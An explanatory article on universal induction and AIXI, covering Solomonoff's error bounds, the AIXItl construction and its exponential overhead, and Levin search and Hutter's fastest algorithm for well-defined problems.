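# AIXI's computational overhead, and what a universal learner can get from a poor reward signal

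## What are universal induction and AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the research institute IDSIA in Switzerland, introduced it in 2000. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The reward is a number it receives from the environment after every action, a set-up called reinforcement learning. No computer can run AIXI. It defines what an ideal learner would do with unlimited computing power, and Hutter, Quarel and Catt still call it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

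AIXI combines a method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. The rule comes from standard decision theory and is to take the action with the highest expected total reward. The method of prediction, now called universal induction, was published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, more than three decades before AIXI. Most of what is unusual about AIXI comes from universal induction.

### Programs as hypotheses

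Suppose a source prints bits one after another, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. A statistician would normally begin by choosing a family of models. Solomonoff chose the largest family a computer can express, which is every program that prints bits. Each program is a hypothesis about the source, and it is kept as long as its output agrees with the data. This follows Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that fits. Simpler explanations get more weight, following Ockham's razor.

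Solomonoff measures simplicity by program length. The programs are strings of bits that run on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine, which can run any program that any other computer can run. A program of l bits gets the weight 2^(-l), so each additional bit halves the weight. This weight is also the probability of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

Three competing programs are enough to show the method at work. Their lengths are invented for the illustration.

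| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 01010101… |
| Repeat 011 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 01101101… |
| Print 01 three times, then only 1s | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 01010111… |

All three programs fit the first two bits, 01. For the third bit, the first and last programs predict 0 and the middle one predicts 1. Adding up the weights gives 0 a probability of 33/65, or 51%, which is close to even. The third bit turns out to be 0, which rules out "repeat 011". The next three bits don't change the relative weights of the two remaining programs, because both predict the same values. They disagree on the seventh bit, and their weights are 32 to 1, so the method predicts 0 with probability 32/33, or 97%. If the seventh bit is 1 instead, the longer program immediately takes over, since the method keeps every program that fits the bits so far.

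The true calculation runs over infinitely many programs, including some that copy out the rest of their own code. Half of those output a 0 next and half output a 1, so together they behave like a fair coin. The mixture therefore covers noisy sources as well as regular ones, even though each program is deterministic.

An object's complexity K is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. It is usually called Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff had introduced it as an auxiliary concept while developing his prior. A string of a million ones has a very low K because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. The complexity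 of a random source is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, so a fair coin is very simple even when the record of its tosses is complex.

Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no program can compute K, which is a severe disadvantage. One can approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but no general test can confirm that the latest one is the shortest.

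### How much error the method allows

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his mixture makes only a limited amount of error, however long it runs. Write μ for the true source and ξ for the mixture. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to each possible next bit, square these differences and add them. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, states the bound on the expected total over all steps in this form:

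$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}}\big(\xi(x\mid\text{past})-\mu(x\mid\text{past})\big)^2\Big]\;<\;K(\mu)\,\ln 2+c$$

The constant c depends on technical details of the reference machine, not on the source or the amount of data. If we ignore c, the total squared error for a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits is at most 1,000 × 0.693, or about 693, no matter how many predictions are made. Some texts give half this figure. Solomonoff (2003) does so in the main theorem of *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* because he counts the error on only one of the two symbols.

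For a source without noise, the proof runs as follows. The shortest correct program starts with a share of at least 2^(-K) of the total weight. Whenever a bit arrives, the programs that predicted the other bit are eliminated, and the correct program's share of the remaining weight grows. If the mixture had given the actual bit a probability of one half, the share doubles; if it had given the bit 90%, the share grows by a ninth. A share cannot exceed one, so it can double at most K times. The mixture can therefore give the wrong bit the higher probability at most K times, here 1,000. The factor ln 2 comes from converting doublings to squared errors. If the mixture gave the actual bit the probability a, the squared error over both symbols is 2(1 − a)², which never exceeds −ln a. Those logarithms add up to at most K ln 2, which therefore also bounds the total squared error.

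It is hard to do much better. Suppose a source plays back an arbitrary list of 1,000 bits and then prints zeros forever. Averaged over all such lists, every predictor guesses 500 of those bits wrong, because the earlier bits carry no information about the later ones. A method that makes around 1,000 errors in the worst case is therefore within a factor of about two of what any method could achieve without advance knowledge. Universal induction is economical with data in the sense that its error is limited to roughly the amount of information it lacked. The limit also grows only in proportion to K, the length of the source's shortest program. If that program fills a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the limit on total error is about 5.5 million, which is large but far smaller than the number of programs of that length, 2^8,000,000.

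If the source is noisy, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. Hutter bounds the number of extra mistakes universal induction makes by H + √(4EH + H²), where E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors and H is about K ln 2. Suppose K is again 1,000 bits and noise makes the informed predictor wrong one time in ten. Over a million bits it makes 100,000 errors, and universal induction makes at most about 17,400 more, which is 1.7% of the predictions. Over ten million bits, the extra errors are at most about 0.5% of the predictions.

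The theorem does not determine when the errors occur. They may come early, or a large part of them may come after a long stretch of near-perfect forecasts. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are tiny and then faces linguistics questions. Nobody would expect its errors to stay small. The bound still holds because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra, so K was larger all along than the early success suggested. Hutter shows that if the predictor first receives relevant information z, the bound shrinks to roughly ln 2 times the complexity that remains once z is known.

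### What the choice of machine changes

Program length is relative to a programming language, and so, it would seem, is everything above. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff also proved, limits the damage. Take two reference machines, U and V. Since U is universal, someone can write an interpreter for V that runs on U. Any program for V, with the interpreter placed in front of it, becomes a program for U that does the same thing. Hence

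$$K_U(x)\;\le\;K_V(x)+c_{UV}$$

for every object x, where $c_{UV}$ is the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for a short sequence and for an encyclopaedia.

For prediction, changing the machine changes the error bound by a fixed amount. A 2,000-bit interpreter adds at most 2,000 × ln 2, or about 1,386, to the bound of 693 in the earlier example. The weight of the correct program may shrink by a factor of 2^2000, but the bound depends on the logarithm of the weight, so more data can make up the difference.

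Hutter describes K as "nearly independent" of the machine. That is fair for large objects and long runs of data, but misleading for short ones. In the table above, if the third program took 5 bits on another machine instead of 15, the forecast for the seventh bit would change from 97% for a 0 to 97% for a 1. The interpreter can also be arbitrarily long, since one can always design a more awkward machine. Solomonoff treats the freedom to choose a machine as useful, because a researcher who already knows something about the subject can build in short names for the relevant concepts, which lowers both K and the error. The choice matters more for an agent that acts on its predictions, because a badly chosen machine can lead it into behaviour that it never corrects.

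### From prediction to action

A weather forecast does not change the weather. An agent, by contrast, partly determines what it sees next, and Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's method begins by letting the programs read the agent's actions as input. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

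$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's mixture. Each q is a program that stands for a possible environment, ℓ(q) is its length, and U is the reference machine. The condition under the sum picks out the programs that, given the agent's actions, reproduce the history so far followed by one imagined future. AIXI learns only through this condition, which removes programs that contradict the history and leaves the weights of the rest unchanged.

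The agent tries to maximise the quantity in the square bracket, which is the total reward from the present cycle k to the final cycle m. The sum omits past rewards because no action can change them.

Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the bracket. The agent takes the maximum over its actions because it chooses them, and an average, weighted by the mixture, over the observations and rewards because it doesn't. The order matters because the agent will choose its second action after seeing the result of its first. A chess program searches its tree of moves in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over the environment's possible responses.

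A small example shows why this alternation matters. Suppose two environments are equally likely. In one, a left button gives a reward of 1 and a right button gives nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. A third button gives 0.6 in both. With one cycle to live, the agent should press the third button, since 0.6 beats an expected 0.5. With two cycles, it should press the left button first. That gives 0.5 on average and reveals which environment the agent is in, so it can get 1 in the second cycle. The expected total of 1.5 beats the 1.2 from pressing the third button twice. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance would expect only 1.0 from any two presses of the left and right buttons, so it would choose the third button both times. AIXI therefore experiments because of the alternation, without a separate bonus for curiosity, provided that enough cycles remain for the knowledge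 to increase its total reward.

The agent's lifetime, m, determines how many cycles remain. The number of future cycles the agent considers is its horizon. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move, and the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game. An agent with a horizon of one cycle would play very bad chess, even if the reward counted the pieces on the board after every move. Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate does not remove this arbitrariness, because it only replaces an explicit horizon with an effective one. He also considers a discount under which the horizon grows with the agent's age, and remarks in the 2000 paper that people aged k years do not usually seem to plan for much more than the next k years.

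In the formula, the reward $r_k$ and the observation $o_k$ are both inputs. AIXI has no access to the purposes of whoever set up the reward, so it has to work out from the numbers it receives what makes them go up, using the same elimination of programs. Nonzero rewards can be very rare, as in the chess example.

Solomonoff's bound carries over to this setting, but it guarantees only that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent experiences. It does not guarantee accurate predictions about the consequences of actions the agent never takes. Because AIXI chooses an action by comparing it with the alternatives, its behaviour may not converge to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start, even when its predictions do converge. Hutter acknowledged this gap in the first year of the theory and hoped it would prove harmless.

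### Computing steps and cycles

AIXI's definition puts no limit on computation. With two possible actions, two possible responses and a hundred cycles ahead, the alternating maxima and sums alone cover 4^100 futures, or about 10^60. The mixture behind them has infinitely many terms, which is why AIXI cannot run on any computer and why Hutter devised a computable version, AIXItl. The theorems about AIXI don't measure computing steps, so when Hutter conjectures that no agent could learn significantly faster, he means in fewer cycles, or exchanges with the environment.

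A problem can require little data but a great deal of computation, or the reverse. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. AIXI weighs programs by length alone, so it needs very little data to learn to decrypt these messages, because the rule has a short description: factor the key, then apply the standard decoding formula. But no practical amount of computing can find the factors of a large key. Estimating a coin's bias to within one percentage point, by contrast, takes about ten thousand tosses but only a single division.

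A faster machine shortens the calculation within a cycle, but the agent still needs data from the same number of coin tosses or drug treatments. Hutter names this separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the key insights that "allowed for an elegant theory of AI". The drawback is that a theorem about cycles doesn't show whether the agent will ever finish its first one.

Statements about computing time usually use order notation, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input but omits constant factors. A method takes O(n²) steps on an input of size n if, for some fixed number c and all sufficiently large n, it takes at most c·n² steps. Suppose that one method sorts a list of n items in n² steps and another in 10^12·n steps. The first is O(n²) and the second is O(n), but the second is faster only on lists of more than a trillion items. On a list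 of a million items, it is a million times slower. O(1) stands for any quantity with a fixed upper limit. The constant c in Solomonoff's bound is an O(1) term, and so is the length of an interpreter between two reference machines, whether it is two thousand bits or two billion.

"Constant" in such statements means only that a number stays the same while some other quantity grows. Hutter writes that if a program exists that outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor". That factor doubles with every bit added to the program's permitted length, though it does not increase with the time the program takes per cycle.

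## How large is the overhead, and where does it come from?

No algorithm computes AIXI, so it has no running time from which to calculate a slowdown factor. The enormous constant factor that people often attribute to AIXI applies instead to AIXItl, Hutter's computable version.

### Why AIXI has no running time

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, one could write an environment that runs a copy of it to calculate AIXI's next action. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as calculated, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onwards.

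This environment is also a program, so AIXI's mixture includes it with some positive weight w. By assumption, AIXI always acts as calculated and receives no reward. Its forecast of the reward from its own actions therefore converges to the true value of zero and at some point falls below w, with expected rewards measured on a scale from 0 to 1. But deviating would have an expected reward of at least w, because the history is consistent with this environment, which rewards deviation. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

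Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, meaning that a program can print a sequence of answers that eventually settles on the right one. One can stop the program at any time and read its latest answer, but cannot tell whether that answer is final. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

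AIXI does not meet this standard in general, and one reason is ties. When two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a program that estimates their values ever more closely may keep switching which one it ranks higher. Its choice of action then never settles, even though its estimates converge to the right value. Hutter wrote in 2003 that an algorithm exists whose outputs eventually converge to AIXI's action, but this can fail when actions tie.

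The remedy is to ignore tiny differences in expected reward. An agent is ε-optimal if its expected reward always stays within a small margin ε of the best possible. Such an agent can take either action in a tie, and Leike and Hutter show that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable on any reference machine. *On the Computability of AIXI* adds that the margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little expected reward.

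This positive result depends on how one defines expected reward over an unlimited future. Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop printing, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited horizon counts only rewards in worlds that go on forever. An agent that follows it would choose a reward of 0.01 in a world that continued without any further reward over a reward of 1 in a world that ended immediately afterwards. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that counts every reward received.

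Their strict proof that AIXI is not limit computable applies to the original definition, on a reference machine built for the proof. On that machine, even the ε-optimal version is not limit computable. Under the corrected definition, they prove that AIXI is uncomputable and lies at most one level above the limit-computable functions, but not that it reaches that level. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore states only that exact AIXI "may be as hard as" that higher level.

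Limit computability helps little in any case. Leike and Hutter also construct a reference machine on which ε-optimal AIXI is uncomputable even under the corrected definition. On that machine, no program can calculate how long to wait for a good answer, because an agent that waited that long would be computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats uncomputability as the main difficulty with AIXI and describes the algorithms that approximate it as impractical.

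### How AIXItl works

To get an agent that can run, Hutter considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Ideally, the agent would also run in t steps per cycle and do at least as well as all of these programs, but he doubts that such an agent exists. He settles for one that takes c·t steps per cycle, where c is a constant of about 2^l.

An old idea in computer science is to run all of the roughly 2^l programs of up to l bits and use the best output. The problem is recognising which output is best. Someone searching for the factors of a number can check each candidate by multiplication, but an agent cannot try an action, count the reward over the rest of its life and then go back to try another. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter calls this selection the difficult part,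 especially because it must not take too long itself.

Hutter's solution requires every program to print, in each cycle, an action and an estimate of the total reward to expect if the agent follows that program from now on, which he calls the claimed reward. AIXItl performs the action with the highest claimed reward. Any program could print an enormous number, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof that the claimed reward never exceeds the true expected reward, whatever the history, though it may be lower.

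"True" here means the expected reward according to AIXI's mixture of environments. No program can compute this value exactly, but one can compute a lower bound. The value is a sum of contributions from all the environment programs that fit the history. If rewards are never negative, leaving some contributions out can't increase the sum. So a program can take a few environment programs that reproduce the history, simulate its own actions in them, multiply the resulting rewards by the weights and print the total. With more time, it can include more environments. Hutter uses this method to show that there are provably valid programs whose claims converge to the highest expected reward that any policy can reach.

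AIXItl runs a setup phase once and then a loop. L is the permitted proof length in bits.

1. Write down every string of L bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed system of formal logic, that some program's claims are never too high. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Add a timer to the rest. If a program has not printed its action and claim within t steps of a cycle, stop it and count its claim as zero.
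4. Run all remaining programs on the history so far. Each one continues from where it stopped in the last cycle, so it can reuse earlier work.
5. Perform the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive an observation and a reward, and go back to step 4.

Here is one cycle with four programs and invented numbers.

| Program | Action | Claimed reward | True expected reward | Proof of validity |
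|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 3 | 4 | yes |
| B | right | 5 | 6 | yes |
| C | left | 90 | 1 | none |
| D | wait | 2 | 8 | yes |

AIXItl moves right. Program C is ineligible because no valid proof could exist for it. Program D would have been the best choice, but it isn't selected because its claimed value is so low.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl covers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most L bits. AIXItl is, in his words, "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program. The costs are

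$$\text{setup: }O(L^2\cdot 2^L)\qquad\qquad\text{each cycle: }O(2^l\cdot t)$$

The setup is an additive overhead because its number of steps does not depend on the agent's lifetime. It comes from checking 2^L candidate proofs at about L² steps each. The factor 2^l in the second formula is the multiplicative overhead. It is the number of programs AIXItl has to run because it cannot determine in advance which one will be best. AIXItl's own code is short, consisting of a fixed routine and the three numbers l, t and L.

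Hutter defines "effectively more or equally intelligent" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. One program ranks at least as high as another if its claimed reward is at least as high in every cycle and after every possible history. AIXItl always uses the highest claimed reward, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the construction.

The proofs of validity guarantee that the program AIXItl follows is worth at least its claimed value, which is at least as high as each rival's. In the example, B is certain to be worth at least 5, more than is proved for A or D. But the guarantee doesn't cover a rival's true value, which for D is 8.

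AIXItl also compares the programs' claims anew in each cycle. Suppose a program correctly claims 10 in the first cycle, and AIXItl follows it. In the second cycle the same program claims 0, which is valid because claims may be too low. If the highest claim is now 1, from another program, AIXItl switches to that program and may collect a total reward of only 1. The theorem still holds because AIXItl had the highest claim in both cycles, but a guarantee about claims is weaker than one about the reward the agent actually collects.

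Hutter lists several limits himself, including that AIXItl beats only programs that can justify their actions with a high claim. He doubts that a program beyond a certain level of complexity could find good actions without some kind of justification, but accepts that it may be impossible to turn that justification into a bound on expected reward in reasonable time. This restriction seems serious. A chess program that picks strong moves by recognising patterns may have no way to calculate a lower bound on its future reward across a mixture of all computable environments, in which case AIXItl would rate its moves poorly however strong they were.

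Another limit arises when control passes from one program to another, because the new program has to continue from a situation that other programs created. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is much harder than starting the next game. He expects little trouble when the agent's lifetime divides into loosely connected episodes.

Finally, a program's claims may always be valid even though no proof of this exists, or none that is short enough. Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as l, t and L all grow without limit. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whether one can show that AIXItl converges depends on the strength of the proof system.

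### The running times in numbers

The table is for a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers if each arithmetic operation counts as a step. Every program gets a million steps per cycle, so t = 10^6. Order notation leaves out a constant, which is assumed to be one.

| Program length l | Number of programs, 2^l | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 second |
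| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 19 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days |
| 70 bits | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |

Forty bits can store five characters of ordinary text, and a hundred bits can store about twelve. A one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits, so the factor is about 10^2408.

Faster hardware helps very little. Each doubling of speed allows programs to be one bit longer, so a computer a million times faster could handle programs 20 bits longer in the same time. Reducing t from a million steps to a thousand would also save enough time for ten more bits, but each program would then have only a thousand steps to choose an action.

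Memory use grows at the same rate, because AIXItl has to store every program's working memory between cycles. If all 60-bit programs are candidates and each needs a kilobyte of working memory, the total is about a billion terabytes.

Not knowing the environment in advance increases a universal learner's computing time far more than the amount of data it needs. One more bit of program length adds about 0.69 to Solomonoff's error bound, but it doubles the running time of every AIXItl cycle.

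The setup takes much longer than the cycles. With L = 1,000, checking about 10^301 strings at a million steps each takes 10^307 steps, or 10^289 seconds on the same computer. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof. The proof has to describe the program whose claims it certifies, so Hutter expects L to be much larger than l. Even with L = 100, the setup would take about 400 million years.

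The setup happens only once, and any number of agents could share the resulting list of programs. But an agent with l = 60 and L = 1,000 would have to run for about 10^283 cycles before those cycles had used as much computation as the setup. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the bound on time per cycle.

### A simpler version that costs even more

Before he introduces AIXItl, Hutter considers a more direct way to make AIXI computable. One keeps AIXI's formula but restricts the mixture to environment programs of at most l bits that run within t steps. The agent then plans as AIXI does, by working through all possible futures up to its horizon. If there are A possible actions, P possible percepts (combinations of observation and reward) and h cycles to look ahead, each decision takes on the order of

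$$(A\cdot P)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

steps. With 4 actions, 16 percepts and a horizon of 10 cycles, the first factor is 64^10, or about 10^18 branches. Since 64^10 is the same number as 2^60, looking ahead ten cycles costs as much as 60 additional bits of program length. At l = 40, the time for one decision rises from 1 second to 40 billion years. Every further cycle of foresight multiplies it by another 64.

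AIXItl avoids this factor because each candidate program does its own planning within its t steps, but planning still uses up those steps. In a million steps, a program that examined every branch could look only three cycles ahead, since 64³ is about 262,000 and 64⁴ is almost 17 million. Programs that look further need shortcuts, and AIXItl benefits from any short, provably valid program that has them.

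Hutter compares the simpler agent with one that already knows the environment and plans by exhaustive search, not with clever programs of this kind. The simpler agent takes about 2^l times as long. He calls agents that rely on exhaustive search "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view", because a chess player who works that way plays badly in any reasonable time. AIXItl's guarantee covers a much more useful class of programs, though only those that can justify their actions.

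*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment, like RSA decryption, can have a short program and still take extensive computation to predict. The time limit excludes such environments from the restricted mixture, although they may carry a great deal of weight in AIXI's own mixture. Hutter's examples of environments that are hard to calculate include strategic opponents and the chemistry of biological molecules.

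AIXItl can sometimes use a proof to avoid running a slow program. For instance, a short program can compute the digits of π slowly, while a longer one computes them quickly. If one can prove that both give the same digits, a claim can use the short program's greater weight without running it.

The factor 2^l remains even without planning or proofs. An agent that only predicts has no actions to plan, and it can judge its programs by how well they have forecast the data so far rather than by proofs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a time-limited predictor of this sort that can compete with every fast and short expert, but its running time is still larger than the expert's by a factor exponential in the expert's length. The exponential factor therefore comes from trying all programs, which any universal method of this design has to do. Hutter found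 a way to avoid the multiplicative factor for well-defined problems, but only with an even larger additive term.

### Is AIXItl only brute-force search?

Critics in online discussions of AIXItl argue that its theorem is trivial. They take solving problems in general to mean solving them without knowing anything about the domain. Every candidate solution is then equally likely to be right, and a failed attempt gives no clue about where to look next, so no search method can do better than brute force. On this view, the theorem is close to a tautology and irrelevant to real problems, which have structure that any sensible program can exploit.

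The critics are right about AIXItl's outer procedure, which goes through every string of L bits and runs every program that qualifies. Hutter himself writes that AIXItl constructs its proofs "by blind exhaustive search" and considers it inferior to human thinking in computing time, though not in the quality of its outputs.

Their explanation of the theorem is wrong, however, because the theorem does not assume that all solutions are equally likely. AIXI's mixture favours short programs, and in a world without regularities AIXI would have nothing to learn. (The no-free-lunch theorems, by contrast, deal with averages over all possible problems.) AIXItl also searches through methods rather than answers. Suppose the task is to find a name in a sorted list of a million entries. Brute force may have to read all of them, while binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, needs about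 20 comparisons. If a short and provably valid program uses binary search, AIXItl can follow it and find the name within that program's 20 comparisons. The overhead comes from all the other programs that AIXItl has to run at the same time.

In practice, though, the waste means that anyone with useful knowledge of the domain should be able to beat AIXItl on equal hardware. With a budget of 10^24 steps per cycle, AIXItl can run all 60-bit programs for a million steps each. A designer with the same computer can write a program of several megabytes and give it all 10^24 steps. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the designer's program is longer than l and takes more than t steps per cycle.

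Such knowledge is often missing, as defenders point out. Nobody could write down the rules of human language well enough to program them, for example, and defenders argue that this gives an advantage to a method that needs no assumptions about the domain. But large language models learn from text by gradually adjusting billions of parameters, which requires neither handwritten rules nor trying every program.

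A well-chosen programming language can also make the constants much smaller, as some defenders point out, but someone has to know what to build into the language, and that brings back the domain knowledge that the method was supposed to do without. Domain knowledge can also enter through what the agent reads. Even a very short program can run a large piece of code that it finds in its first observation, so the search only has to cover what nobody has supplied. Hutter mentions this possibility and says it would be "cheating" to claim afterwards that the system contained no special-purpose algorithms.

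Hutter offers a better defence. He agrees that running all programs side by side is an elementary idea, and regards the rule for selecting among them as his contribution. This seems fair, because most uses of exhaustive search need a quick test for a correct answer, and an agent doesn't have one. Requiring each program to output a value, and accepting only values that provably aren't too high, solves this problem. It is also the part of the construction that takes the most computation, since the search for proofs accounts for the 10^307 steps of setup.

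Hutter also argues that he has reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but it alone would not produce a good driver, because nobody has defined good driving as precisely as the rules define a win at chess. Once someone supplies the reward and the three limits, AIXItl is a definite procedure that ends after a known number of steps. Hutter calls this a nontrivial result, but admits that the problem seems to have moved to a different level.

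The difficulty of the remaining problem depends on l, and nobody knows how large l would have to be. Hutter considers it possible that evolution has built a large amount of hard-to-obtain information into the human brain, in which case a short and elegant definition of intelligence would lack the important part. If the shortest program that acts as capably as a person has a million bits, AIXItl would have to run about 10^301,030 programs in every cycle to be sure of including it.

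## Can the factor be removed without giving up universality?

AIXItl gives every eligible program the same t steps in each cycle. Its running time therefore depends on the longest programs it permits, even when a very short one would be good enough. Levin search, an older universal method, gives short programs more time. Its running time also has a factor of 2^l, but l is the length of the program that solves the problem, and the method needs no preset limit on program length or running time.

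Leonid Levin stated the underlying theorem in a single sentence of his 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, without describing the algorithm. Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov supported the paper on condition that it also included Levin's results on the equivalence of several hard search problems, and those results made the paper famous.

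### How Levin search works

Levin search is for problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as factoring. The search runs every possible program in parallel and gives a program p of length l(p) a share of 2^(-l(p)) of the computing time. It stops as soon as any program prints an answer that passes the check. If p needs t steps to produce a correct answer, including the time for the check, the whole search takes at most

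$$2^{l(p)}\cdot t$$

steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the cheapest combination of length and running time sets the limit. A 30-bit program that takes a thousand steps would cost about 10^12 steps, while a 10-bit program that takes a million steps would cost only about 10^9.

A real computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in phases. In phase i, every program of length l ≤ i runs for at most 2^(i-l) steps. The next phase restarts them all with twice the time. Suppose the task is to factor 8,051 and there are only three programs, with invented lengths and step counts.

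- Program A has the code 0 (1 bit). It prints 7 and then runs forever.
- Program B has the code 10 (2 bits). It tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors and needs 83 steps.
- Program C has the code 110 (3 bits). It looks for factors close to the square root and needs 8 steps.

| Phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 4 |
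| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 53 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 109 |

In phase 6, program C runs long enough to compute that 90² is 8,100, which exceeds 8,051 by 7², so the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, or 83 and 97. Without C, program B would have found them in phase 9.

The formula gives 2^3 × 8 = 64 steps for C, but the search took 109 because each phase repeats earlier work. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) reproduces a short proof by Solomonoff that limits this loss. No program's code is the beginning of another's, so the shares add up to at most one. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to and including it take fewer than 2^(i+1). For a program that exactly fits its last time limit, as C does, the total is less than 2^(l+1)·t, or 128 steps for C. If a program narrowly missed the previous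 limit, the total can be up to twice this bound.

The search has to check each answer because the first one printed may be wrong, as program A's is. Almost all short programs print something useless, and without the check, the search would stop at the first of them. The check also has to be fast, because the search may have to repeat it for a huge number of candidates. Levin search is poorly suited to multiplying two large matrices, since checking a proposed product takes about as long as computing it by the methods Hutter considers.

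Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that don't fit Levin search at all. Levin search needs a quick way to check candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning doesn't have one, which is why AIXItl relies on proofs of validity.

There is also strong evidence that no cleverer schedule could remove the exponential factor. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that the slowdown of a universal search cannot be polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP. If a puzzle has an n-bit solution, a program that simply prints the solution is only slightly longer than n bits and takes about n steps. If the slowdown grew only as a power of the program's length, the search would solve every such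 puzzle in a time that grows as a power of n, because it would reach the printing program by then.

### Hutter's algorithm

Trevisan's result concerns a factor that multiplies the running time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced this factor to 5 by replacing the check with proofs. The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program p* that solves it. Hutter's algorithm then runs three processes side by side.

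- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same result as p*, and never takes more than t_p(x) steps on an input x, it adds p and the time bound to a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the input at hand, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one. It divides its time as Levin search does, so a short program with a short formula for its time bound gets a large share.
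- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and before each run it switches to a better program if B has found one. When a program finishes, C prints the result and everything stops.

The result needs no check, because C runs only p* and programs proven to agree with it. The factor 2^l disappears because only one program at a time gets a large share of the computer's time. Process B still works on many candidates in parallel, but it only computes how long they would take, which is usually far quicker than running them. If a program takes 2n³ steps, for instance, calculating 2n³ takes only a few multiplications.

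Hutter's theorem holds for every program p that has such a proof. If time(t_p(x)) stands for the number of steps needed to compute the time bound, the total is at most

$$5\cdot t_p(x)\;+\;d_p\cdot \text{time}(t_p(x))\;+\;c_p$$

with the constants

$$d_p=40\cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}\qquad\qquad c_p=40\cdot 2^{\,L+1}\cdot O(L^2)$$

Here l(t_p) is the length of the program that computes the time bound, and L is now the length of the proof that qualifies p.

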